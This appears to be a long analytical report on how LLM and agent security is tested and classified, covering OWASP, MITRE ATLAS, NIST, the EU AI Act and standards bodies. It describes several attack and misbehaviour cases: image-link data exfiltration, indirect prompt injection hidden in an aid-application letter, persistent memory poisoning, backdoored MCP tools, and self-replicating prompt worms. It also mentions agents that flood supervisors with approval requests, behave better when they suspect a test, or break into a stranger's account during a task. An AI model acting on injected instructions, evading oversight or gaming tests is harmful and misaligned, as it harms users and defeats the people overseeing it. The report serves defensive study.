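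One probe is based on EchoLeak. It prompts the model to write an image link whose web address contains private information, using formats that Aim Security published, and a detector checks the reply for such a link. The probe tests only this step of the attack, not whether a stranger's email can reach the model or whether the surrounding software loads the image. A model could therefore fail the probe even if the product it runs in blocks all outside images.

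In garak's reference pages, this probe is tagged LLM02 and LLM06, which fit OWASP's 2023 numbering. Anyone who looked up LLM06 in the 2026 order, as Real Python gives it, would mistakenly record a data leak as unbounded consumption.

### What a pass rate means

garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better, but scores from different probes cannot be compared, because one probe may simply use harder prompts.

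A model can also score well because it lacks an ability. In NVIDIA's example, an old GPT-3 model resisted most prompts written in codes such as Base64, probably because it could not decode them. The more recent ChatGPT was much more susceptible.

To put the scores in context, garak compares each result with those of a reference group of models, with no more than two from any one provider. The comparison is a Z-score:

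Z = (target's pass rate − group's average pass rate) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the models in the group pass a probe 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A model that passes 85% of the time has a Z-score of +1.5, well above average, but it still fails 15% of the time.

garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains how the tool reduces all these results to one score. It grades the pass rate and the Z-score from 1 (awful) to 5 (great) and keeps the lower grade, so a model gets little credit for beating its peers on a test that nearly all of them fail. It then sorts the grades into two tiers, takes the harmonic mean of each tier and combines the two in a weighted mean. The harmonic mean gives extra weight to bad results. Grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary average of 4 but a harmonic mean of 2.5. This is a sensible way to stop three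 good results from hiding a terrible one, but it cannot account for an attack that no probe tried.

### What fills each row

Promptfoo, another open-source tool, offers the OWASP list as a ready-made set of tests and produces a report card with a result for each entry. The table, based on Promptfoo's guide to the list, shows how it tests six of the ten entries. The guide still uses the 2025 edition.

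| OWASP entry | What the tool does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Generates hostile prompts and rewords them using known jailbreaks | Whether other wordings would work |
| Supply chain | Runs the same tests on different models or versions, and scans model files for malicious code | Whether the model learned a backdoor whose trigger is not in the tests |
| Data and model poisoning | Looks for harmful, false or inconsistent answers | Who can alter the training data, and whether there is a backdoor |
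| Improper output handling | Asks for web page code and checks that it contains no script | Whether the surrounding software would run a script if it received one |
| Excessive agency | Tries to push the model beyond its role or permissions | Whether it has permissions it does not need |
| Unbounded consumption | Asks for endless repetition and checks that the reply is cut short; repeats requests to test limits | Whether someone has capped the total bill |

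Promptfoo's developers admit that the tool can only help detect the effects of poisoning, not directly prevent it. Its standard tests for poisoning are "harmful", "overreliance" and "hallucination". The last two are also its standard tests for misinformation, and "overreliance" is also listed under excessive agency. The same overreliance prompts can therefore help fill three rows of a report card. None of the three tests is likely to find a backdoor, since the tester does not know its trigger.

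A smaller tool, ZIRAN, publishes a table of how many attacks it has for each entry. The table lists 52 for prompt injection and 51 for sensitive information disclosure, but 12 for model denial of service and none for the supply chain. Prompts are easy to write and send, which probably explains much of this difference. To check a supply chain, a tester has to find out where the models, data and software came from, and prompting the chatbot may not reveal that.

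ATLAS is harder to turn into prompts because some of its tactics happen outside the target system. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* lists "mapped checks" for AI Attack Staging, among other tactics, but in the Proofpoint case the attackers did their staging on their own computer. Prompts sent to the target can test whether it reveals information useful for staging, but not the staging itself.

The word "coverage" can also make a test sound more thorough than it is. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), from the security company NVISO, selects three Promptfoo tests to achieve "complete test coverage of the access control" of an application. The tests check whether users can reach functions they should not, whether they can reach records they should not, and whether the application enforces roles. These are reasonable categories of failure, but an application may have dozens of functions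 and thousands of records, and a mistake in the permissions for just one of them can be serious.

### From single prompts to whole attacks

OWASP's guidance on red teaming is broader than its Top 10. Promptfoo's guide describes four phases, in which testers examine first the model, including its alignment and biases, then the safeguards and document retrieval around it, then the whole system and its suppliers, and finally its behaviour in live use with people and other agents. Running a library of prompts covers only part of this work.

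Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure in a particular business. Promptfoo's *OWASP red teaming* recommends involving people outside the technical team and gives the example of an assistant that should not make bookings. The reply "I've booked your flight to Paris" fails the test. This is a sound rule for judging replies, but a tester would have to check the booking system to find out whether the assistant booked anything.

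MITRE imitates a whole attack. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that let defenders carry out known attacks against their own systems. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and testers can swap in different models. MITRE plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for emulating attackers. A team with little time can use the maturity labels in ATLAS to start with attacks that are already in use.

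This method can find failures that appear only when several steps combine, as they did in EchoLeak. But it takes more effort than sending prompts, and testers learn little about new attacks from a script based on a known one.

ATLAS can already determine what people test when they start from its list of tactics, though the evidence here is a single exercise at BUBT, a university in Bangladesh. Participants searched the list for tactics that applied to an assistant that reads outside documents. They found indirect prompt injection, a good choice for this kind of assistant, and that lookup "decided what to build and test for".

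### What researchers have tested on agents

In September 2026, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, compared the known threats to AI agents with the attacks that researchers had actually carried out. They searched six databases and repositories for work published since 2022 and selected 66 studies. From these they drew up 32 families of threat and recorded four things about each:

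- the part of the system it affects, such as the agent's memory or tools;
- the boundary it crosses, such as the one between an agent and a person;
- the security property it violates;
- the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested it.

For a closer look, they kept only studies that carried out a concrete attack on an agent, described it in enough detail and published something others could inspect, such as code or prompts. Only 22 qualified. Sixteen tested agents working alone and six tested groups of agents. Seven of the 22 tested a defence. In 13, the attacker had only black-box access, so this research is closer to real attacks than much of the earlier work on images.

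Prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools received the most attention. Baek and colleagues found less on human oversight, attacks that persist from one session to the next, and weaknesses in governance. An agent might undermine oversight, for example, by sending a supervisor so many approval requests that the supervisor stops reading them. A library of prompts cannot easily test this, because the result depends on how tired or distracted the supervisor is. Tests also miss problems if a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

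The survey covers 11 benchmarks, which are sets of tests that teams can reuse. Ten of them test single agents, and ten come from studies already among the 22, so the benchmarks are not independent evidence that the field has neglected groups of agents. Baek and colleagues say that the gaps apply to the studies they selected, not to all research. Their requirement for public material also excludes companies' private tests, which may be extensive.

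OWASP's *AI security testing* already tells testers to look for attacks that spread between agents and for abuse when one agent delegates work to another, but testers will find fewer published tests to copy for these than for ordinary prompt injection.

The results for groups of agents are also hard to summarise in one score. One study in the survey intercepted messages between agents and found that chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next, were particularly vulnerable. Another measured how much private data leaked between agents and found that chains were generally among the safer arrangements. Both results can be correct because the studies gave the attacker different powers and measured different harms.

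Even "attack success rate", the most common measure, has no fixed meaning. In one benchmark an attack succeeds when the model writes forbidden text, and in another when an agent completes a harmful task. Baek and colleagues propose separating three levels: the attack changes what the model writes, changes what the agent plans or chooses to do, or causes verifiable harm. In the flight example, the reply about Paris shows only the first level, while a booking in the airline's system would show the third.

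### Full coverage and a patient attacker

Feffer and colleagues warned in 2024 that red teaming can become "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer. A coverage table can have this effect because a filled row, like a NIST code, does not show how hard anyone tried. A related lesson in Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". A benchmark repeats known tests, while a red team should also look for harms that nobody has written a test for.

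The gap can be large. Suppose a shop's chatbot can issue refunds. A tester sends it 100 prompts for each of OWASP's ten entries, and it passes all 1,000. The report shows all ten categories covered and a 100% pass rate.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the messages an attacker might write would get a refund the customer is not owed. If the 100 prompts in the relevant category are a random sample of all the messages an attacker might write, there is a 0.99^100 = 37% chance that none of them gets a refund and the report shows no failures in that category. An attacker who sends 300 messages has a 1 − 0.99^300 = 95% chance of getting at least one refund.

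Unlike that attacker, who is only guessing, an adaptive attacker reads each reply and changes the next message. If stories about lost parcels seem to get further than direct demands, the attacker will tell more of them. If this raises the chance of success to 5% per message, 60 messages would give a 95% chance of a refund.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not, so the exact figures would differ. The number of attempts still matters a great deal. If the shop locks an account after ten suspicious messages, the adaptive attacker's chance of success on that account falls to about 40%. The lock would make the shop considerably safer without changing the chatbot's score on the original 1,000 prompts.

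Baek and colleagues recommend that people who test defences state the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and whether the attacker adapts to the defence. The shop would learn more from a report that a tester who could see every reply got no refund in 300 attempts than from a report that the tests covered all ten categories.

The lists are still useful for planning tests. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that a common standard helps everyone because no two evaluations of AI tools will be exactly alike. Two suppliers who run the same version of the same tests can at least compare results. A list also makes omissions visible. Users of ZIRAN can see that its supply chain row is empty and that they need to check suppliers in some other way, which they might not have thought of if the tool had listed only the attacks it had. Coverage is a good measure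 of what a team remembered to test, but buyers should not accept it as a measure of how hard the system is to attack, because it is a poor one.

### What NIST's proof shows

The proof that NIST announced in June 2026 addresses the more basic question of whether any fixed set of safeguards could block every harmful prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) presents the proof, which builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

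Vassilev uses a later version of Gödel's result, by Gregory Chaitin, about the length of computer programs. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times. Most texts of that length have no such pattern, so no short program can print them. In Vassilev's preprint, the argument runs as follows:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words.
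2. Choose a large number, n. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is therefore true that no program of n bits or fewer can print them.
3. Suppose a checker could verify this fact about even one prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts one, and prints that prompt.
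4. The search program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If n is a billion, that is about 30 bits. The whole program is far shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program this short can print.
5. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a fact, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. NIST describes the result as proof that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules.

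That conclusion does not follow from these steps. The checker cannot verify a fact about the length of programs, but a safeguard can block a prompt without establishing that fact. The policy already blocks the prompts used in the argument. The theorem also applies to a filter that refuses every message, yet no harmful prompt gets past that filter. Such a filter would be useless, so a proof about evasion would have to include a requirement for how many ordinary requests a system must still answer.

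NIST's practical conclusion has better evidence. In the largest benchmark in the survey, people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and Vassilev describes the success rate as nearly perfect. Those models date from 2025, but the reason Vassilev gives for such failures still applies. Human language is ambiguous, so a request such as "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief.

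Even without Gödel's argument, a finite set of tests cannot in practice cover every prompt. Using only 26 letters and a space, someone can write about 10^143 different messages of 100 characters, and real models accept far longer ones. Message length is limited, so a tester could in principle try them all, but Vassilev points out that Earth does not have enough resources to do it. Even a million prompts are a tiny sample, so passing a test of that size cannot show that no harmful prompt would work.

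Testing and safeguards are still useful. Vassilev notes that the proof does not show attackers how to find a successful prompt, and that new rules can block prompts that worked before. Some protections also do not depend on recognising a harmful prompt. For example, the shop's chatbot cannot issue refunds if it lacks permission to, however the prompt is worded.

NIST recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to safeguards, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly from successful attacks. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers can spend. For the shop, whether this works depends partly on how much a successful message is worth. Few people would send 300 messages to get one $40 refund, but a criminal who could reuse a successful message on thousands of orders might send many more.

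## 2024 to 2026: the categories enter laws, standards and procurement

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists attacks in Article 15 that "high-risk" systems have to withstand. These systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. A company that ignores an item in Article 15 may be breaking the law, which is a more serious risk than disappointing a buyer by leaving a row of OWASP's list empty in a test report.

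The fifth paragraph, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also requires, "where appropriate", measures against five things. The table compares them with Microsoft's 2019 list, which came two years before the Commission proposed the Act, and with NIST's 2025 index.

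| Item in the Act | The Act's explanation | Microsoft, 2019 | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data set | Poisoning | Data poisoning (.013) and its variants |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating "pre-trained components used in training" | Backdoor; supply chain | Model poisoning (.011, .026, .051) |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to cause a mistake | Perturbation; physical adversarial example | Evasion (.022, .025) |
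| Confidentiality attacks | None | Model stealing; model inversion; membership inference | Most of the privacy entries (.031 to .039) |
| Model flaws | None | No attack; the six unintended failures come closest | None |

The first four items cover most of what researchers were studying when the Commission wrote its proposal. They leave out some attacks, mainly reprogramming, which is on Microsoft's list and in which an attacker makes a model do a different task. Attacks that overload a system are also missing.

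### Where the list came from

The Commission's April 2021 proposal listed only three items: data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. In March 2022 Eva Maydell called for "high but realistic standards" on cybersecurity in the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), which she prepared. By June the committee had proposed adding model poisoning, confidentiality attacks and the term "model evasion". The amendment, in the committee's final opinion (European Parliament, 2022), gives no reason for the additions. The full Parliament adopted the same wording in June 2023. The final Act kept all of it except the closing phrase "which could lead to harmful decision-making".

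When a law cites a taxonomy by name or copies wording from an earlier text, that is evidence of influence. A law can also resemble a taxonomy because both use the field's ordinary terms, so resemblance alone is not evidence of influence.

The Act explains model poisoning with the unusual phrase "pre-trained components used in training". Other specialists define the attack differently. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), for example, describes it as tampering with the model itself, usually during an update or while many devices train a shared model. The Act's phrase also appears in the committee's amendment, Parliament's position and a draft European standard, so these texts clearly copied one another.

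The link between the Act and the taxonomies is much weaker. Article 15 cites none of them, and terms like "data poisoning" were common by 2021. The taxonomies may have influenced the Act through *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published four months before the Act was proposed. The report lists two Commission departments as observers of its expert group, including DG CONNECT, which is responsible for AI policy. Officials may have taken ideas from the group's work, but their presence does not prove it.

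### Prompt injection and tools

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, three months after the committee proposed its longer list. When Parliament adopted that list in June 2023, OWASP's volunteers were already working on their own, which put prompt injection first. Legislators had another year before the Act was final, but they did not add prompt injection.

The attack can still fall under the Act. One of AESIA's two running examples is a system that automatically grants public aid. If an applicant hides a line in a supporting letter telling the model to treat the household as having no income, the applicant is trying to alter the system's output by exploiting a vulnerability, which the general duty covers. The letter is arguably also an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

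Whether the applicant is an "unauthorised third party" is less clear, since the office invited the application. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) places jailbreaks under the cybersecurity duty. Users who jailbreak a model often have permission to use it, so the applicant would probably also count as an unauthorised third party under the same reading.

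Misuse of tools is harder to place. If the aid system also has permission to send payments, a hidden instruction could make it pay a criminal. None of the five items covers whether the system needed that permission, which is the concern behind OWASP's "excessive agency". *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, stresses that the requirement applies to the whole AI system and not just to the model. A regulator could therefore ask about permissions under the general duty, but a provider who works only through the five items might never consider them.

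### How far "model flaws" can stretch

"Model flaws" is the only one of the five items that does not describe an attack. On its own, the term could cover almost any defect, such as a tendency to invent facts or to pursue a goal by harmful means. It would then include the unintended failures that Microsoft listed in 2019 and left out of the matrix a year later.

The surrounding text makes such a broad reading unlikely. Paragraph 5 begins with third parties who exploit vulnerabilities, and Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties". On the narrower reading, a flaw matters under paragraph 5 because an attacker could use it.

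AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, interprets the term broadly within that limit. It includes defects in the model, such as design errors and biased or incomplete training data, and defects in how a company connects the model to other software. The second group includes outputs that reveal too much, as Proofpoint's email scores did, and contracts with suppliers whose security is poor. The guide even lists a failure to consider which attacks might occur. AESIA acknowledges that many of these problems border on ordinary cybersecurity.

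This broad reading encourages providers to look beyond the model, and it would cover a language model's inability to separate instructions from data. But if a badly drafted contract counts as a model flaw, the term no longer helps anyone decide what to test. AESIA avoids relying too heavily on the term by warning that its catalogue is not exhaustive and by describing threats that the Act does not name, including overloading a system and reading secrets from a chip's power use.

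The English version of the guide mistranslates model inversion attacks as "investment attacks", because the Spanish word *inversión* means both "inversion" and "investment".

Failures without an attacker fall under paragraph 4, which covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in a system or its surroundings. Nolte and colleagues also divide the article this way, assigning unintentional causes to paragraph 4 and deliberate attacks to paragraph 5.

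The Act's duty on attacks is stricter than its duty on errors. The Commission's proposal required systems to be resilient to both. The industry committee changed the duty on errors to "as resilient as possible", and the final Act kept that wording but left the duty on attacks unqualified. For systems that keep learning in use, the committee also wanted the paragraph on errors to cover deliberate manipulation. The final Act left this out, which separated accidents from attacks more clearly.

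Suppose the aid office asks its system to clear a backlog, and the system closes hundreds of applications without assessing them, though nobody has attacked it. A lawyer could call this a fault under paragraph 4, but the remedies given there as examples are backups and fail-safe plans, and a backup copy of the same model might close the same applications. Article 14, on human oversight, would probably help more, because it requires that people be able to monitor a high-risk system and stop it.

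### What the draft European standard does with the list

Article 15 does not specify how to defend against any of its five items. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the technical detail. If the Commission accepts their standard and publishes a reference to it, a provider who follows the standard will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

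CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), came out in May, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments until July 15. The draft's scope copies the Act's five items almost word for word from a sentence that legislators last changed substantially in 2022. Each item has its own section of measures. The Act calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, so each section has five parts named after those verbs, for a total of 25.

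The draft's introduction refers to "exploitation of model flaws", and a later heading on testing also uses the word "exploitation". The draft therefore seems to use the narrower reading, in which flaws matter because attackers use them.

A sixth section covers threats to generative AI, including language models. It takes up about a page and has no separate headings for the five kinds of measure, while the sections on data poisoning and model poisoning take up about two or three pages each. The standard therefore covers prompt injection, but as an addition to an older structure. Page counts are a crude measure, since a short section can contain a strict requirement, but a provider who uses the headings as a checklist will find 25 items for the threats on the Act's list and one for the newest kind of attack.

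The definitions do more to update the Act:

- *Data poisoning* includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use, although the Act mentions only training data.
- *Confidentiality attacks* include stealing a system prompt, as well as membership inference and model extraction.
- *Direct* and *indirect prompt injection* have separate definitions, as they do in ATLAS.
- An *adversarial example* involves a "small perturbation", as in the equation that researchers used for images.

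The applicant's hidden line fits the definition of indirect prompt injection. It could also count as data poisoning if the system retrieves the letter from a store of documents. It fits "adversarial example" poorly, because a sentence of plain instructions is not the kind of small input change that image researchers meant. Two assessors could classify it differently and look for different safeguards.

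The draft cites ISO/IEC 27090, a draft international standard, for its definition of data poisoning, and gives "causative attack", the Berkeley group's 2006 term, as another name. The draft also has a heading on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, another early academic category. These are some of the clearest signs that academic vocabulary has reached European regulation, though through other standards rather than directly from the research.

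The draft lets a provider use alternative measures when a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. This is realistic, since NIST warns in its taxonomy that many defences work badly. But compliance will then depend heavily on how critically someone reads the justification.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, providers have until December 2, 2027 to meet the requirements for the uses listed in one annex of the Act, such as recruitment and public benefits. The committee's list of attacks will be five and a half years old by then. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the requirements apply from August 2, 2028.

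### Loss of control in the same law

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The makers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. An EU code of practice from July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show they comply. It names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

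Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code does not require an attacker, and it mentions misalignment and deception by a model as possible sources. The same law therefore covers both threats to a system from outsiders, in Article 15(5), and cases where the model itself can be the source of danger, in the code.

A practical reason for the difference is that the company that trains a model can study its aims and change its training, whereas a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model usually cannot. But if the aid office's supplier builds an agent on a small model that falls outside the rules on systemic risk, nobody has to follow the provisions on loss of control for that agent. Only paragraph 4, the requirements for human oversight and the Act's general duties to manage risk apply to the supplier.

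The rules for general-purpose models also took effect earlier. Lucilla Sioli, director of the Commission's AI Office, said in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* that from August 2 the Commission could demand information, access models to evaluate them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Regulators could therefore investigate a model maker over loss of control more than a year before Article 15's list of attacks applied to anyone.

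### From names to controls in the United States

The United States has no general law like Article 15, and NIST's taxonomy is voluntary. The taxonomy's categories affect organisations mainly when someone connects them to controls, which are specific safeguards that an auditor can check. For example, a control for the category "indirect prompt injection" might deny an agent permission to send payments.

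Federal agencies already choose their controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53, which includes controls on who can log in, what each account may do and which events a system records. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), slides from a January meeting, lists overlays in development for agents, language models, prediction and classification.

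MITRE's SAFE-AI framework explicitly uses the ATLAS taxonomy, mapping its threats to controls in the SP 800-53 catalogue. An agency can therefore start from an attack and find safeguards that its auditors already recognise. However, a mapping shows only that a control is relevant to a threat. For example, limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from an injected instruction, but the model may still follow the instruction.

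NIST had been working on a common vocabulary since 2019, yet the workshop slides list "Lack of common taxonomy" among the main themes it heard from project participants. According to another slide, AI and cybersecurity specialists use different terms. The complaint may be wider than attacks on models, since the project also covers criminals who use AI and defenders who use it to protect networks. Even so, ten months after the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, publishing definitions had evidently not been enough to make people use them.

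Security chiefs told NIST that they were too busy with daily operations and would benefit from help setting priorities. Unlike NIST's index, OWASP's ranking is meant to provide that help.

**Defence contracts.** A provision of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to build that framework into existing requirements for contractors. The framework must cover risks from insiders, data poisoning in the supply chain, adversarial tampering, and the theft or exposure of AI systems. These categories are familiar, but that alone does not show that Congress took them from NIST or MITRE. NIST's direct influence is on method, because the framework is to draw on its existing security publications.

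Contract terms may matter more than voluntary guidance, because a supplier that ignores them can lose the sale. It is hard to tell which guidance protects agents best. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to groups of AI agents. OWASP's work on agents had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, while a toolkit from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office scored highest for developing and operating systems.

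The ranking warrants caution because Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to propose about 1,700 candidate threats and relied on one certified specialist for the first review. They also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with 65.3% coverage overall. Their comparison is more useful as a list of things a buyer might ask about than as a measure of protection.

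### A defence in Texas

Some US states reward companies that follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is a separate document from the taxonomy that defines attacks. The framework describes a process for governing, identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI, including unfairness and unsafe behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues call the taxonomy the framework's "companion", and the workshop slides list the two as separate projects with different speakers.

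A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system intended to encourage people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as through red teaming or other testing. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a supplement to the framework, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

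The profile mentions prompt injection and data poisoning among its security risks, so a company that follows it will encounter some of the taxonomy's categories. But the company could qualify for the defence without using the taxonomy or its codes. Texas legislators rewarded a way of managing risk, so their law is not evidence that they adopted NIST's classification of attacks.

The incentive could still increase testing, since a company that finds a problem itself is in a better legal position than one that waits for the state to find it. The Texas defence depends on whether the tests found the violation, not on how many categories they covered.

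### The British code and the ETSI standard

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) then based a standard, EN 304 223, on the code. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223* dates the standard to December 2025. ETSI is separate from CEN and CENELEC, and it did not write the standard in response to the Commission's request under the AI Act. Following the standard may improve a company's security, but the company cannot assume that it has met Article 15.

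Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and "model obfuscation" among the risks behind the standard. The wording comes from the British code, another clear case of copying. Both texts name indirect prompt injection, which makes them more current than the AI Act.

Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)* describes 13 principles across five stages of a system's life. In the design stage, for example, developers should assess risks early and make it possible for people to monitor the system and intervene. A team can follow this advice before a new type of attack has been named, and human intervention is useful whether an agent is obeying a criminal or acting on its own. However, broad principles are harder to check. An auditor can ask for the results of a poisoning test, but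 people can more easily disagree about whether a company has done enough to "assess risks early".

### Liability for what a model does

Legislators can also make developers liable for harm without first listing the ways it might happen. In the US Congress, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act (unrelated to MITRE's SAFE-AI) would make developers liable for harm from their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

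This approach covers people whom the security lists largely overlook. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to collect unpaid bills, and the agent breaks into a stranger's account because that seems the quickest way to find an address. The company may have lost no data, and no attacker instructed the agent, so the case fits badly in a list of attacks on the company's system. But the stranger has been harmed, and under the draft the developer could be liable.

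The draft would reduce, but not remove, the need for a category. If a criminal's hidden instruction caused the break-in, the developer might argue that the model was attacked and that the criminal should pay. The stranger might reply that the developer intended neither the break-in nor the model's obedience to the criminal. A court would then have to decide whether a model's action can count as unintended when an attack caused it, and the answer could determine whether the stranger gets any money.

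## 2025 and 2026: attacks on AI agents are added

OWASP, Microsoft, MITRE and NIST all extended their taxonomies to AI agents between February 2025 and November 2026. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. An attacker who fools one may get it to act directly, whereas a person usually still has to act on a chatbot's bad answer. Most of the additions concern tools, memory, borrowed permissions and other agents.

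A malicious tool can harm an agent's users even if nobody tricks the model. Many agents load tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to other software, and anyone can publish an MCP tool. In a case that MITRE cites, models called a tool to send email through the service Postmark, as their users asked, and a backdoor in the tool passed the users' private messages to an attacker.

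Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it arrived. Microsoft's testers showed this in 2025 with an email assistant that decided what to remember. They emailed it an instruction to forward certain messages, and the assistant stored the instruction and later followed it. The attack worked 40% of the time. When the testers told the assistant to check its memory before replying, which would make it more useful to an honest user, the success rate rose above 80%.

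An agent also acts with permissions that someone has given it. For example, a company might give its personnel agent access to every salary record because managers need those records. An employee who cannot open them may be able to get the agent to reveal one. The access log would look normal, since the agent stayed within its permissions. The usual remedy is to limit the agent to the access of the person it is working for at the time.

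Agents that work together read each other's messages. An attacker can instruct one agent to do something harmful and then to copy the instruction into its next message, so one message can infect a whole group. Nguyen and colleagues call this a self-replicating prompt worm. They also describe a less dramatic problem, in which one agent takes the wrong user number from a conversation and the next agent uses it without checking.

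### OWASP's questions and Microsoft's grid

OWASP published *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* in February 2025, ten months before its Top 10 for agents. It describes 15 threats, numbered T1 to T15, without ranking them. Readers answer a series of questions about whether the agent decides for itself which steps to take, relies on memory, uses tools, depends on logins, needs people to approve its actions, or works with other agents. Each "yes" leads to a group of threats.

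This solves a problem with OWASP's ranked lists, where a risk could rank low just because many applications lacked the feature that caused it. A team whose agent moves money will reach tool misuse even if few other agents do so, and a team can skip memory poisoning if its agent has no memory. But a team with a complicated agent answers "yes" to everything and gets all 15 threats, with no advice on where to begin.

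Microsoft's April 2025 whitepaper sorts failures by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are new with agents or already existed in other AI systems. The table gives a few examples of each.

| | New with agents | Existing, but more serious or more likely in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Impersonating an agent; interfering with the way a system creates new agents; jailbreaks that work only across several agents | Memory poisoning; incorrect permissions; getting round human approval |
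| Safety | An organisation that hands so much work to agents that its staff forget how to do it | Invented facts; misread instructions |

Separating old problems from new ones helps a company that has already secured a chatbot and wants to know what else an agent needs. The division is debatable, however. Microsoft counts memory poisoning as an existing problem, although its test depended on an assistant that could store an instruction and act on it later.

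The safety row brings back failures that need no attacker, which Microsoft had listed in 2019 and the 2020 matrix left out.

### ATLAS 5.0

MITRE added its first large set of agent entries in autumn 2025, in version 5.0 of the ATLAS data. It developed the entries with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents and had already published an open-source AI Agents Attack Matrix. Zenity is usually credited with 14 new techniques, but MITRE's release notes list 15 new entries, made up of seven techniques and eight sub-techniques (more specific versions of a technique).

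Several of the entries could form the steps of one attack:

- The attacker finds out how someone has set up the agent, including which tools it has and which events make it start work.
- The attacker takes passwords or keys from its configuration.
- The attacker poisons the agent's context, either in its long-term memory or in a single conversation thread.
- The attacker uses the agent's own tools to collect data and send it out.

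Another entry covers "triggered" prompt injection, in which the planted instruction takes effect only after a later event. MITRE also renamed an older technique, "LLM Plugin Compromise", as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". OWASP had dropped its entry on insecure plugins a year earlier, but software attached to a model could still do damage.

Version 5.0 also introduced MITRE's three maturity labels, which describe the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

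These labels show whether MITRE has documented an attacker using a technique, not how difficult or dangerous the technique is. In the July 2026 release, MITRE labels reading a target's technical blog posts as only "feasible". Anyone with a browser can do that, so the label must mean that MITRE has no documented case of an attacker doing it. A single incident is enough to make a technique "realized", so that label doesn't show how often the technique has been used.

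A technique and its sub-techniques can also have different labels. "Manipulate AI Model" is "realized", as is its sub-technique for hiding ordinary malware in a model file, but its sub-technique for poisoning a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is only "demonstrated". The better-documented threat is therefore a file that a malware scanner might catch, but a manager who reads only the main entry could conclude that criminals are already retraining models to misbehave.

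Published figures for the size of ATLAS disagree, mainly because MITRE keeps adding to it. Version 5.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for version 5.1, released in November 2025. The added tactic is lateral movement, which covers how an attacker spreads from one part of a system to another. MITRE notes that agents are attractive targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

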